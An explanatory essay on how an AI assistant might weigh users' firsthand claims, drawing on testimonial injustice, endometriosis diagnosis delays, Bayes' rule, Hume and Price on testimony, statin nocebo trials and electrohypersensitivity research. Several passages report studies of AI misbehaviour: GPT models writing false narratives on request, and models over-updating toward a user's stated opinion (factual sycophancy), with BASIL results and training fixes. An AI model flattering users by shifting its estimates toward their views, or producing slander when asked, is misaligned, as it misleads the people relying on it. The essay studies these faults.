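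Kay and colleagues argue that people often see AI models as objective and may believe them over someone with firsthand experience. A patient whose doctor and family already doubt their account would be worse off if the doctor and family could also cite a chatbot's answer against it.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. For the first kind of injustice, Kay and colleagues rely on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In January 2023, its staff asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, to write up 100 false narratives, and it complied with 80. GPT-4 complied with all 100 that March. One narrative claimed that grieving parents from the Parkland school shooting were hired actors, so the output did discredit real witnesses. But the testers had asked for falsehoods, and Kay and colleagues call the exercise a simulation. The results show that two old models would produce slander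 on request, but not whether they would disbelieve a user who was a Parkland parent.

Their evidence on language comes closer. Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 in Arabic and Hebrew about deaths in particular airstrikes, and its figures for Israeli strikes were higher in Arabic. The language of a question can therefore affect the answer, and it often indicates who is asking. But none of the examples shows a model rejecting its user's report because of who the user is.

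Testimonial injustice, as Miranda Fricker defines it, requires prejudice, so an assistant that ignored every user's unsupported word equally would not commit it. That policy could still affect some groups more than others, because researchers have studied some groups much less, and the published record will more often omit or misdescribe what happens to people in those less studied groups.

### Nine years to a diagnosis

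Endometriosis gives some idea of the harm disbelief can do. In this condition, tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, often causing severe pain. It affects about 1 woman in 10. The charity Endometriosis UK reported in 2026 that diagnosis in the UK takes an average of 9 years and 4 months, up from 8 years in 2020. In its survey, 39 percent of respondents had seen their family doctor ten or more times before anyone suspected the disease.

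In a separate report with the charity Cysters, Endometriosis UK put the average time to diagnosis for people from ethnically diverse communities at 11 years, even though they went to their doctor sooner. Much of the extra delay came after they reached a gynecologist, when they waited 4 years for a diagnosis, compared with 1 year and 10 months for patients generally. Prejudice of the kind Miranda Fricker describes would produce this pattern, but so might language barriers or differences between hospitals.

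Nobody has measured how much of the delay in diagnosing endometriosis happens because doctors don't believe patients. The closest evidence is a survey of 150 Romanian women who reported a surgically confirmed diagnosis, published in *Physician Communication, Repeated Healthcare Encounters, and Diagnostic Delay in Endometriosis* (Mandici, Matasariu and colleagues, 2026). The women had waited an average of 9.1 years for a diagnosis. The 76 percent who said that doctors had minimized their symptoms had waited an average of 10.0 years, and the rest had waited 6.0. If minimizing caused the whole difference, it would account for about 3 years, or a third, of the average delay.

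That third is a rough estimate and is probably too high. A woman who sees doctors for ten years has more chances to meet a dismissive one than a woman who does so for six, so the delay could lead to the dismissals. Mandici and colleagues also recruited through patient groups and asked about events that were often many years old. Sixty-eight percent of the women thought better communication could have brought an earlier diagnosis, but they could not observe whether it would have.

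Other research suggests that diagnosis is delayed for several reasons. *Factors contributing to the delayed diagnosis of endometriosis* (Li, Feng and Ye, 2025) combined ten studies and found effects of similar size for patient factors, such as putting off a visit, and doctor factors, such as misdiagnosis (1.94 and 2.00 standard deviations). These figures don't show how much of the delay each accounts for. Interviews in *‘I don’t know what normal has been’* (2025) suggest that family and friends also cause delay by telling women that their pain is normal.

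A doctor can believe a patient and still miss the disease. When Mandici and colleagues asked women what had been most lacking, 34 percent of those who answered named professional competence and 11 percent named attentive listening. NCEPOD's *Endometriosis* (2024), a British enquiry that drew on 941 patients and 309 sets of case notes, attributes the dismissal of symptoms to clinicians' lack of awareness of the condition.

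Endometriosis supports default trust less than it first appears to, because the patients weren't contradicting the published consensus. Medical guidelines list their symptoms, so a doctor who called the pain normal was ignoring the guidelines as well as the patient. An assistant that held to the published record would have raised endometriosis at once. The case shows the harm of disbelieving people about their own pain, which hardly anyone defends in principle. A condition that the record doesn't yet contain, such as long COVID in early 2020, is a better test of the harm from siding with the record against a patient.

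### Speakers without a reputation

Some users lie. If Reid's ratio held for users, an assistant that believed a million reports would accept about 10,000 lies, while one that disbelieved them all would reject about 990,000 honest reports. The ratio was Reid's guess, and honest people also make mistakes, but it shows that the existence of liars doesn't by itself justify disbelieving users in general. Lies would have to be common, or do much more harm than honest reports do good.

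Reid thought that people lie only when tempted, so it makes sense to ask what a user would gain by lying. Falsely reporting ringing ears only gets a user advice about a problem they don't have, but falsely claiming to be a pharmacist may get them information about lethal doses. Models readily defer to claimed credentials, which adds to the temptation. Believing the user by default is also riskier when the claim is about somebody else. If a user writes that a neighbor poisoned their dog and asks for help with a public accusation, the neighbor will suffer if the assistant is wrong to believe it, and isn't there to respond.

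A user who lies to an assistant can avoid the consequences people face when they lie to each other. A farmer who invents floods will eventually lose the village's trust, but with an assistant the farmer can open a new chat and start again with full credibility. In Reid's account, adults learn from being deceived, and Diller notes that computer models of testimony pair a part that takes in information with a part that tests beliefs and removes false ones. An assistant has little evidence for testing beliefs this way, since it rarely hears how things turned out. Still, a false report that it accepts usually stays in that one chat.

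Default trust is different from sycophancy, though the two might look alike. An assistant that trusts by default accepts the farmer's report the first time and gives it no more weight when the farmer repeats it angrily. It also believes the user's reports when they count against what the user wants. If the farmer hopes to build a barn on the field and mentions the floods only in passing, the assistant should bring the floods up again.

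A harder problem arises when two users disagree. Suppose the farmer's neighbor tells the same assistant, in another chat, that the field has never flooded. A villager who heard both accounts would have a reason to doubt each. The assistant hears them separately and has no specific reason to doubt either, so it believes both, and may tell the farmer to move the sheep and the neighbor to buy the land. It could avoid contradicting itself by telling each user that its advice depends on their account. But the neighbor needs to know how likely the land is to flood before buying it, and a rule that only sorts reports into believed and doubted can't give a probability.

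## The case for weighing the user's claim as evidence

A third view does give the neighbor a probability. It treats a user's report as evidence alongside the map, the leaflet and anything else the assistant has, and the assistant should change its estimate only as much as that evidence warrants. Suppose the map and the history of similar fields suggest a 20 percent chance that the bottom field floods in most years. The farmer's report might raise the estimate to 67 percent, and the neighbor's contrary report might lower it to 8 percent. With both reports, the assistant would estimate 40 percent. In separate chats the two users still get different figures because they supplied different evidence, but a buyer who is told "8 percent" has a reason to ask others in the village before buying.

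### Multiplying the odds

The rule for moving the estimate carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. It is simplest when we work with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If H is the claim and E is the new evidence, then:

P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)]

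P(H) is the prior, the probability assigned to the claim before considering the new evidence, so the first bracket is the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which Goldman also applied to experts' endorsements. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, on the left. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The farmer's report had a ratio of 8, and the neighbor's had one of one third.

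*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this multiplication as its benchmark for a rational agent. One advantage is that the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the final estimate.

The user whose ears began to ring two days after the first tablet claims that the tablet is the cause. Ringing has many causes, so suppose the tablet causes only 2 percent of the ringing among people who take it. Suppose also that the ringing starts within a week of the first dose in 80 percent of the cases caused by the tablet and in 10 percent of the cases caused by something else. An early start then has a likelihood ratio of 8. This raises the odds that the tablet is responsible from 2:98 to 16:98, a probability of about 14 percent.

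Of 1,000 people who take the tablet and hear ringing, the tablet caused the ringing in 20, and the ringing started early in 16 of those. It also started early in 98 of the other 980, by coincidence. The user is one of the 114 people whose ringing started early, and the tablet caused it in 16 of them.

Suppose the user, with a doctor's agreement, then stops the tablet for two weeks and the ringing fades. If that result is 10 times as likely when the tablet is the cause as when it isn't, the odds for the tablet become 160 to 98, a probability of about 62 percent. Either piece of evidence alone would have left the tablet the less likely explanation.

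We can multiply the ratios like this only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the tablet is responsible, knowing about the early start doesn't help us predict whether the ringing will fade. They could easily not be independent, because ringing that began last week may be more likely to go away by itself than ringing that has lasted ten years. The figure of 10 therefore has to come from people whose ringing is recent. A second message that only repeats the complaint is an extreme case of the same problem, and has a ratio of about 1.

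### Who decides to write

The 14 percent figure assumes that real cases and false alarms are equally likely to reach the assistant. Under that assumption, it holds even if most people with ringing ears never write. If only one in ten real cases and one in ten false alarms reach the assistant, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 8.

But suppose people with false alarms are much more likely to ask. Somebody who has read a frightening post about the tablet may listen for ringing, notice a faint noise in a quiet room and open a chat, while people with real drug-induced ringing mostly go to the pharmacist. If 40 percent of people with false alarms write in and only 10 percent of those with real cases do, the assistant hears from about 39 people with false alarms and fewer than 2 with real cases out of our 1,000. The ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the first step raises the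 estimate from 2 percent to only about 4. The successful test then raises it to only 29 percent.

Selection can also work in the user's favor. If drug-induced ringing is louder and lasts longer, people who have it may be more likely to write, and the ratio would exceed 8. The assistant sees only the people who write, so it can't tell from its own chats which way selection shifts the ratio. Its developers would have to compare those people with a group surveyed whether or not they had complained.

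### Hume's miracle and Price's newspaper

Philosophers were arguing about this before anybody had the formula. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume wrote, "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." He thought experience teaches us both to trust witnesses and how often the reported kind of event occurs, and that these lessons conflict when the event is very rare. A miracle breaks a law of nature, so he thought all our experience of nature counts against it. He concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If somebody told him they had seen a dead man restored to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the witness was lying or deceived. He added that people enjoy surprise and wonder, which makes false reports of marvels common.

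Suppose a disease affects one person in a million and a test for it errs once in every thousand uses. If a million people take the test, about one of them has the disease and about a thousand healthy people test positive, so a positive result is nearly always false. Most people overrate such a result because they ignore how rare the disease is. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with implicitly identifying this mistake, now called the base rate fallacy.

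Richard Price, a minister who had arranged the publication of Bayes's work after Bayes's death, replied to Hume in 1767 that people accept very improbable things on slight testimony all the time, and are right to. Suppose a newspaper is accurate two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man killed by lightning. Each event is rarer than a newspaper error, so under Hume's maxim we should reject all nine, although by assumption six are true. Lotteries are an even clearer case, because the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet everybody believes the announcement. Hume wrote to Price that this way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

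Price was right about the lottery. Suppose there are a million tickets, and a newspaper misprints the winning number once in every thousand draws. It reports that 482,913 has won. That number had a one in a million chance of winning, and a misprint is a thousand times more likely, so the maxim seems to require disbelief. But a misprint could have produced any of 999,999 wrong numbers. If each is equally likely, the paper will falsely print 482,913 only about once in a billion draws. The report is therefore about 999 times as likely to be true as false.

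A friend who holds one ticket says, "I won." The prior is again one in a million. The friend is more reliable than the newspaper and would falsely claim a win, as a joke or after misreading the ticket, only once in 10,000 losing draws. Among a million such friends, one winner and about 100 losers would say they won, so the chance that this friend has won is about 1 percent.

The two events were equally improbable, and the friend makes fewer errors than the newspaper. The newspaper's report is still more credible because the newspaper would make that particular false report far less often. An error in the newspaper could produce any of a million numbers, and 482,913 is no more likely than the others, while a loser who makes a false claim about the lottery is very likely to claim to have won.

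Price knew that motives matter here. He observed that we readily believe a report that number 1500 was drawn first, but hesitate if the report is that number 1 was, because people might invent the second for effect. He also described a company that has bet on a number. The company will doubt a report of that number from somebody who knows about the bet, but will believe it from a stranger who doesn't. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later calculated how much a motive can matter. In his example, a witness who lies one time in ten announces that number 79 has been drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If the witness has no favorite number, the announcement is 90 percent likely to be true. If the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one out of every nine lies, the probability drops to 7.5 percent.

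People seem to make this adjustment without calculating it. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the best model of how people decide how much advice to take is a Bayesian one in which the listener reasons about the adviser's motives.

But Price went too far in thinking that an honest witness gives the same probability to any event, however unlikely. In one of his examples, a person draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and 1 black one, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that it was black. Price put the odds at nine to one that the witness is right. But in 1,000 such draws, the witness will correctly report about 9 black balls and mistake about 99 white ones for black, so a report of black is right only about 1 time in 12. The philosopher of science John Earman explains in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that the lottery differs from the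 balls because a witness who is wrong about a white ball can only say it was black.

Millican traces both men's errors to a shared assumption that each kind of testimony has a fixed reliability, whatever it reports. Reliability depends on the claim, so an assistant's designers would make the same mistake if they gave users a trust score of, say, 90 percent and doctors a higher one. A user who says that this month's tablets are white, oval and stamped with a particular code is credible for much the same reason as the newspaper, since few mistakes would lead to exactly that description. "The tablet makes my ears ring" is closer to "I won", because most people would jump to that conclusion even if something else caused the ringing.

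### Measuring whether a model moves too far

On this view, factual sycophancy means updating too much on a user's claim, which is close to the definition in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Developers need a way to measure the excess before they can try to reduce it without making models ignore good evidence.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, developed a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end after reading part of it (for instance, whether a dispute between Wikipedia editors will turn into a personal attack), judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether a behavior is socially acceptable. Each question comes with a piece of evidence. In the social acceptability task, the evidence is the country where the behavior takes place. In the other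 two, it is a short scenario that a GPT-5 model wrote to make the outcome more likely.

The researchers then presented the evidence in three ways. In the first, nobody expressed an opinion, and the model was told only that the evidence held. In the second, a third party with a common first name believed in the outcome because of the evidence. In the third, the user stated that belief, using the words "I believe."

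The researchers' descriptive metric is the change in the logarithm of the odds between conditions. It fits Bayes' rule because adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds. If the logarithms are natural, a change of 0.69 means that the model treated the new wording as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The table gives the average changes when the researchers asked for each probability once. It includes two versions of the smallest model that they trained themselves.

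| Model | No opinion to third party's | Third party's to user's | No opinion to user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, after BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
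| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, after BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

All six untrained models shifted their estimates further toward an opinion when the user held it than when a named stranger held it for the same reason. The smallest Llama more than tripled its odds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its odds by about 7 percent, enough to move an estimate of 50 percent to just under 52. For GPT-4o mini, most of the total shift appeared regardless of who held the opinion, so a test without the stranger would have greatly overstated the user's influence.

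The comparison between the second and third conditions is cleaner. In the most direct version of the prompts, the model in the first condition is told to suppose that the evidence is true, whereas in the other two someone only cites it as a reason. Doubt about the evidence itself could therefore explain part of the difference between the first condition and the others.

The normative metric measures whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other. Atwell and colleagues asked each model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't, and for its posterior. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the posterior should be, given the model's other estimates. If a model puts the tablet's prior at 2 percent, and the chances of an early start at 80 and 10 percent, its posterior should be 14 percent. If it answers 30 percent,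 its error is 16 points. If the user's opinion then pushes it to 45, the error grows to 31. But a model that first answered 5 percent, and moves to 12 because of the user's opinion, has cut its error from 9 points to 2.

With no opinion in the prompt, the models' typical error (root mean square) ranged from about 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral. When a model had moved too far on the evidence, then shifted toward the user, its error rose by 3 to 21 points. When it had moved too little, the same kind of shift reduced the error by 9 to 36 points. Atwell and colleagues don't count the reduction as better reasoning, because the model would have moved toward the user anyway. Averaging all the errors can hide the problem completely, and GPT-4o mini's average error fell slightly.

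They also tried to correct the fault by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama. For BayesSFT, which uses supervised fine-tuning, they picked the 200 questions in each task on which the model's answer came closest to Bayes' rule when no opinion was present. They then trained the model to give those same answers in all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they adapted direct preference optimization, which normally uses pairs of replies that people have ranked. They instead ranked each pair by which probability was closer to the Bayesian one.

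Both methods significantly reduced the Bayesian error. The extra movement for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO. But BayesSFT made the model far more responsive to the third party (0.66). When the researchers averaged five answers per question, the total movement was larger after BayesSFT than before training (0.77 against 0.51). So the model now treated the user much like anyone else, but it still gave a lot of weight to an unsupported opinion.

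The models are small, and some of the evidence was poor. In a sample, two annotators judged only 77 percent of the conversation scenarios to be of high quality, compared with 92 percent of the moral ones. The method is also hard to apply to firsthand claims. In all three tasks the user knows nothing that the third party doesn't, so giving the user's opinion extra weight is a mistake. But when a user reports ringing in the ears, "I hear it" and "Emma believes he hears it" are different evidence, and training a model to treat them alike would make it worse. A test of firsthand claims would need a third party who is another witness with the same access to the facts.

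### Guessing the numbers

One objection is that nobody knows these figures. The 2 percent, the 8 and the 10 were all assumptions, so an assistant that told a user "14 percent" would be claiming a precision it doesn't have.

Laplace's answer was that a well-made approximation always beats specious reasoning. Guessing is also hard to avoid, because an assistant that ignores the user's report has in effect given it a ratio of 1, and one that accepts the report outright has given it a very large ratio. Both are guesses, and often worse ones than 8. The assistant doesn't need a single figure either. If the prior is between 0.5 and 5 percent, and the ratio is between 2 and 8, the posterior is between 1 and 30 percent. Every value in that wide range is too low to justify saying "the tablet is doing this", and most are too high to justify saying "the tablet can't be doing this". Asking a pharmacist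 is good advice across the whole range. When the answer does depend on the figure, the assistant can narrow the range by asking the user a good question.

This reply works only if the assistant's guesses respond to the quality of the evidence, and sometimes they don't. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports more than a million trials on six models that had to combine several sources. Fabricated statistics moved the estimate of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, as much as valid statistics did. The same model identified the fabrication every time when it examined the source alone, but it did not use that ability to set the ratio near 1 when it combined sources.

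A second objection is that an assistant can obey Bayes' rule perfectly and still be wrong. BASIL would give a perfect score to a model that was 95 percent sure of a falsehood, as long as its other probabilities were consistent with that belief. The perfectly rational user described by Batista and Griffiths made this mistake by treating examples chosen to fit a guess as a fair sample. An assistant would make the same error if it treated the people who write to it as a fair sample of patients.

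The traditional argument for consistency is that someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. This doesn't mean that consistent probabilities are right, and getting them right takes outside information. Atwell and colleagues used known outcomes, where they had them, to correct the models' priors. Correcting the priors alone made the models less consistent, so they had to carry the correction through to the posteriors as well. For many firsthand claims, however, nobody records the outcome, so nobody can make the correction.

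### When the consensus sets the prior

For a user who is right, the most important objection is that the prior comes from the published record. If the record is mistaken, the assistant will start with a very low prior for the user's claim and explain away each report that contradicts the record. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, a report with a likelihood ratio of 8 leaves the claim's probability below 0.1 percent, and the user will not notice any difference from an assistant that ignored them.

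Hume thought that an Indian prince who had never seen frost "reasoned justly" in refusing to believe the first reports of it. Price discussed a similar story about a king of Siam who rejected an account of water freezing in Europe, and he blamed the king's ignorance. The king had extensive experience of a hot country, but it gave him very little evidence about cold ones.

Price's point suggests that the prior should depend on how likely the published research was to find the effect, so the assistant should apply Bayes' rule to that research as well. A trial of 2,000 people will usually miss an effect that occurs in 1 person in 10,000, so finding no cases has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and hardly lowers the odds that the effect is real. If the tablet affects 1 person in 500, the same trial has only about a 2 percent chance of finding no cases, so finding none is strong evidence against an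 effect of that size. A leaflet that omits a symptom can therefore justify a very low prior for a common side effect, but not for a rare one.

The prior must also never be zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Earman argues that Hume sets the prior at zero when he treats uniform experience as full proof, and that this would bring science to a halt. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay, but physicists spend money looking for it, which would make no sense if they gave it zero probability.

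Enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior above zero, even if none of them is very reliable. Suppose each witness affirms a claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If eighteen such witnesses affirm the claim without having influenced each other, its probability would still rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 60 percent.

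This is a good answer for anyone who can collect the reports, but an assistant usually sees only one at a time. If eighteen users in separate chats describe the same unlisted side effect, the assistant will start from the same prior of 1 in 1,000 each time, because it carries nothing over from earlier chats. It could apply Bayes' rule correctly to what each user wrote and would still tell all eighteen that the effect is very unlikely. To do better, the developer would have to pool the reports, with the users' permission, or the assistant would have to send each user to a regulator that pools them.

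## The case for separating what a user observed from what caused it

Each of those eighteen users would be making two claims, that they have a symptom and that the tablet causes it. A fourth view is that the assistant should judge these claims separately, deferring to users about what they felt, saw or did and to research about causes and general rules. The assistant can accept that a user's ears ring, and that the ringing began two days after the first tablet, without accepting that the tablet caused it.

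Treating users as authorities on what they observed means that the assistant needs a strong and specific reason to contradict them about it. One advantage of separating the observation from its cause is that the assistant can disagree about the cause without doubting anyone's honesty, as with the parents who blame the MMR vaccine. The best evidence for this separation comes from a trial in which the researchers relied on patients' reports of what they felt and found that most of the patients were wrong about the cause.

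### Twelve bottles

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects. Yet trials with more than 80,000 participants had found no more symptoms on statins than on a placebo, a tablet with no drug in it. In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this mismatch with SAMSON, a set of N-of-1 trials, in each of which one person alternates between a treatment and a comparison.

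The researchers recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms, most often aching muscles, and did not intend to restart. Each participant got twelve bottles, one per month, in random order. Four held a statin (20 milligrams of atorvastatin), four held identical-looking placebo tablets, and four were empty. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which tablets were statins. Participants rated their symptoms on a phone app every day, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable, and could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became unbearable. Forty-nine people completed all twelve months.

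| Type of month | Average symptom score | 95 percent confidence interval | Months stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 | 38 of 221 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 | 46 of 213 |

The participants had been right that taking statin tablets made them feel worse. But they felt almost as bad on the placebo, and the difference of 0.9 points between the two kinds of tablet could easily be chance. To put this in one number, the researchers divided the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin:

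nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablets) / (statin − no tablets) = 0.90

So 90 percent of the extra symptoms that came with statin tablets also came with tablets that contained no statin.

The researchers had planned to calculate this ratio for each participant, but some had about the same symptoms on statins as on nothing, or even fewer, and dividing by a number near zero gives absurd results. The planned method produced a ratio of 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, so an independent statistician advised them to pool the scores first. Changing a trial's main calculation after results start to come in is usually a reason for suspicion, but here the average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

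SAMSON also shows a weakness in an experiment many patients try on their own, which is to stop a tablet and see whether they feel better. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50 percent of occasions when the tablet was a statin, and on 60 percent when it was a placebo. Quick relief therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 as evidence for the drug over the mere act of taking a tablet, and the true value may well be 1. The ratio of 10 assumed for the user whose ringing faded after two weeks off the tablet is plausible only against explanations unrelated to taking tablets, such as a loud concert the week before. People also tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so the symptoms would often seem to follow the tablets even if they came and went by chance.

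Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were back on statins, including 10 who had stopped at least one month's tablets early. Another 4 planned to restart, while 18 said side effects still stopped them. Everyone had received their own results and discussed them with a doctor and a nurse. There was no comparison group, so some of the 30 might have restarted anyway, though none had intended to when they joined.

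The trial doesn't rule out that statins cause symptoms in some people. It tested one statin at one dose, on people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks of starting. One participant had marked symptoms in both of their statin months and withdrew before trying a placebo month, so nobody knows what caused the symptoms. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that statins cause milder muscle symptoms in about 1 percent of people, mostly in the first year.

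Reith and colleagues checked 66 other side effects listed in statin leaflets against 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants. They found no reliable excess of 62 of these effects among people who took the drug. The leaflets draw mainly on non-randomized and unblinded studies. An assistant that leaves causes to research therefore can't rely on the leaflet alone, because a leaflet may list effects the drug doesn't have and omit ones it does.

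### Symptoms from expectation

Howard and colleagues attribute most of their participants' symptoms to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. That expectation can come from friends, news stories or the drug's leaflet, and an assistant that recites a long list of side effects could presumably add to it.

In *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice*, Coenen, Hartmann and Büttner (2026) separated the effects of alcohol from the effects of expecting it in a single patient. The 39-year-old man reported that a sip of beer, or even alcohol on his skin, brought on headaches, fatigue and poor concentration for days. His food diary showed no reaction to the small amounts of alcohol in sauces and fruit juice. In five sessions, the doctors put either water or alcohol on the back of his knee while a mask hid the smell, and he rated his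 symptoms from 0 to 10 each day until they passed.

His symptoms depended much more on what he believed the liquid was than on what it actually was. They averaged 1.3 when he knew he was getting water and 5.3 when he knew he was getting alcohol. When the doctors didn't tell him which it was, the average was 2.6 for water and 2.8 for alcohol. When they gave him water and told him it was alcohol, the average was 4.1. This was one man, who went through each condition once and in a fixed order, but the pattern matches SAMSON's.

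Howard and colleagues call nocebo symptoms genuine, and their participants ended placebo months early nearly as often as statin months. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes an experiment in which people with eczema itched more, and activity in parts of their brains increased, when researchers presented harmless salt water as an allergen. Nocebo symptoms are the clearest case for separating what a user observed from what caused it, because the patient accurately reports a symptom but mistakenly attributes it to the drug.

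### Fields that nobody could detect

Some people report that phones, Wi-Fi routers or power lines give them headaches, nausea or bad sleep. *Electrohypersensitivity* (de Vocht and Röösli, 2025) collects surveys in which the share of people who said they were sensitive ranged from 1.5 percent in Sweden in 1997 to 13 percent in Taiwan in 2007. The condition is popularly called electromagnetic hypersensitivity, but many researchers prefer "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields". That name is clumsy, but it separates the illness from the patient's explanation, which it includes without endorsing.

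Many people who attribute their symptoms to electromagnetic fields say they react within minutes, so their explanation is easy to test. In a blinded provocation study, researchers expose volunteers to a real field on some occasions and a sham one on others, without telling them which. *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields* (Rubin, Nieto-Hernandez and Wessely, 2010) reviewed 46 such experiments with 1,175 sufferers and found no robust evidence that the fields set off symptoms.

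The World Health Organization commissioned a newer review of radio-frequency fields like those from phones. The German radiation protection office, the BfS, summarizes it in a 2024 *Spotlight*. The reviewers found 40 experiments, on sufferers and on other people, and made ten comparisons covering headaches, sleep and general symptoms. All ten effects were small and statistically insignificant, and in four of them symptoms were fewer with the field on. The reviewers' certainty in the individual results ranged from very low to high.

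Sufferers also did no better than chance at telling when a field was on. They said "on" more often than other people did, whether the field was on or off, much like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. Yet de Vocht and Röösli note that volunteers did report symptoms when they knew a field was on, and in some experiments when researchers falsely told them it was.

Critics point out that flawed experiments can miss a real effect. Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019), in *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development*, checked 28 studies for 14 kinds of bias, seven of which would tend to hide a real effect and only one of which would tend to create a false one. They found flaws in many of the studies, but the sound ones still suggested that an effect was unlikely. Averaging results across participants could also hide a few truly sensitive people. Researchers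 have looked for such people by testing individuals with the kind of exposure each one blamed, but have not found any so far.

To test the claim that people feel worse near a field, researchers have to measure how people feel. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* argues that tests based on patients' subjective reports can't give credible evidence about the fields. If correct, this criticism would undermine the division between what a user observed and what caused it. But a search for biological markers also has to start from self-reports, because researchers have no other way to decide who is a sufferer.

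In *Individual sensitivity to wireless radiation* (2025), de Vocht and Dariusz Leszczynski, a critic of the provocation studies, agree that nobody has reliably identified a sensitive group, but they leave open whether one exists. They also describe a pilot trial in which some of the 12 participants reported worse sleep near a baby monitor, although standard sleep measurements did not change. The trial was too small to be conclusive. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of exposure over years, which have been studied through weaker observational research.

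Ruling out a router as the cause of someone's headaches doesn't identify the real cause. *Chicken or egg?* contrasts two explanations. In the nocebo account, worrying about the router brings on the headache. In the attribution account, the headache comes first, and the person settles on the router while looking for an explanation. De Vocht and Röösli think recent work favors attribution. If they're right, an assistant that agreed about the router could delay finding the illness that causes the headaches.

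### Experts without certificates

Leaving causes to research sounds less reasonable when the user is a farmer or a mechanic, because it seems to give people with degrees the last word on somebody else's trade. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) offer a way to avoid this by treating expertise as a real ability that may or may not come with a certificate. They distinguish interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge of a field to hold an interesting conversation with the people who work in it, from contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the work itself.

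Sociologists who watched scientists at work found that science depends heavily on craft skills. Collins and Evans conclude from this that no sharp boundary separates a qualified scientist from an experienced practitioner. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction and speak instead of experience-based experts. Their examples include the sheep farmers of Cumbria in northwest England, who in some respects knew more about their contaminated hills than government scientists did.

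Collins and Evans also argue that a scientist outside their own specialty has no more technical authority than any other citizen. Nor is experience alone enough to make someone an expert. In their example, people don't become experts at lying in bed by doing it for years. The experience must also connect with the relevant science, which excludes astrology, though Collins and Evans admit that they have little to say about where that boundary lies.

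They also argue that two groups can combine what they know even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field, and that only this group can take responsibility for doing so. In a chat about the bottom field, that responsibility would fall to the assistant. It would need to know enough about farming to ask whether the water comes over the riverbank or up through the drains, and the farmer wouldn't need to learn hydrology.

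Defenders of the division can accept all this if they stop treating research as something only universities do. If a mechanic replaces a part and the rattle stops, then refits the old part and the rattle returns, the mechanic has compared the engine with and without the suspected cause. Patients who stop and restart a statin do much the same but often reach the wrong answer, partly because expectation can make muscles ache but has no such effect on an engine. Doctors who rely on stopping and restarting can be misled in the same way, so even long experience doesn't help if it never includes the right comparison.

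Under the revised rule, the person with authority on what caused something is whoever has made a comparison that would probably have come out differently if they were wrong. That will usually be a researcher, but if no researcher has studied a farmer's field, it may be the farmer. This improves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because the assistant has to judge each user's comparison instead of just noticing that the claim is about a cause.

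### Stumbling men and hot stoves

A user's report of what they observed can also include inference, because people interpret what they perceive. Someone who reports that a drunk man came out of a bar may have seen only a man stumbling. "My legs ache more when I take the tablet" sounds like an observation but summarizes weeks of memories. Two SAMSON participants had each stopped taking two different statins, yet their severe symptoms did not return when they kept daily scores. Another had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets.

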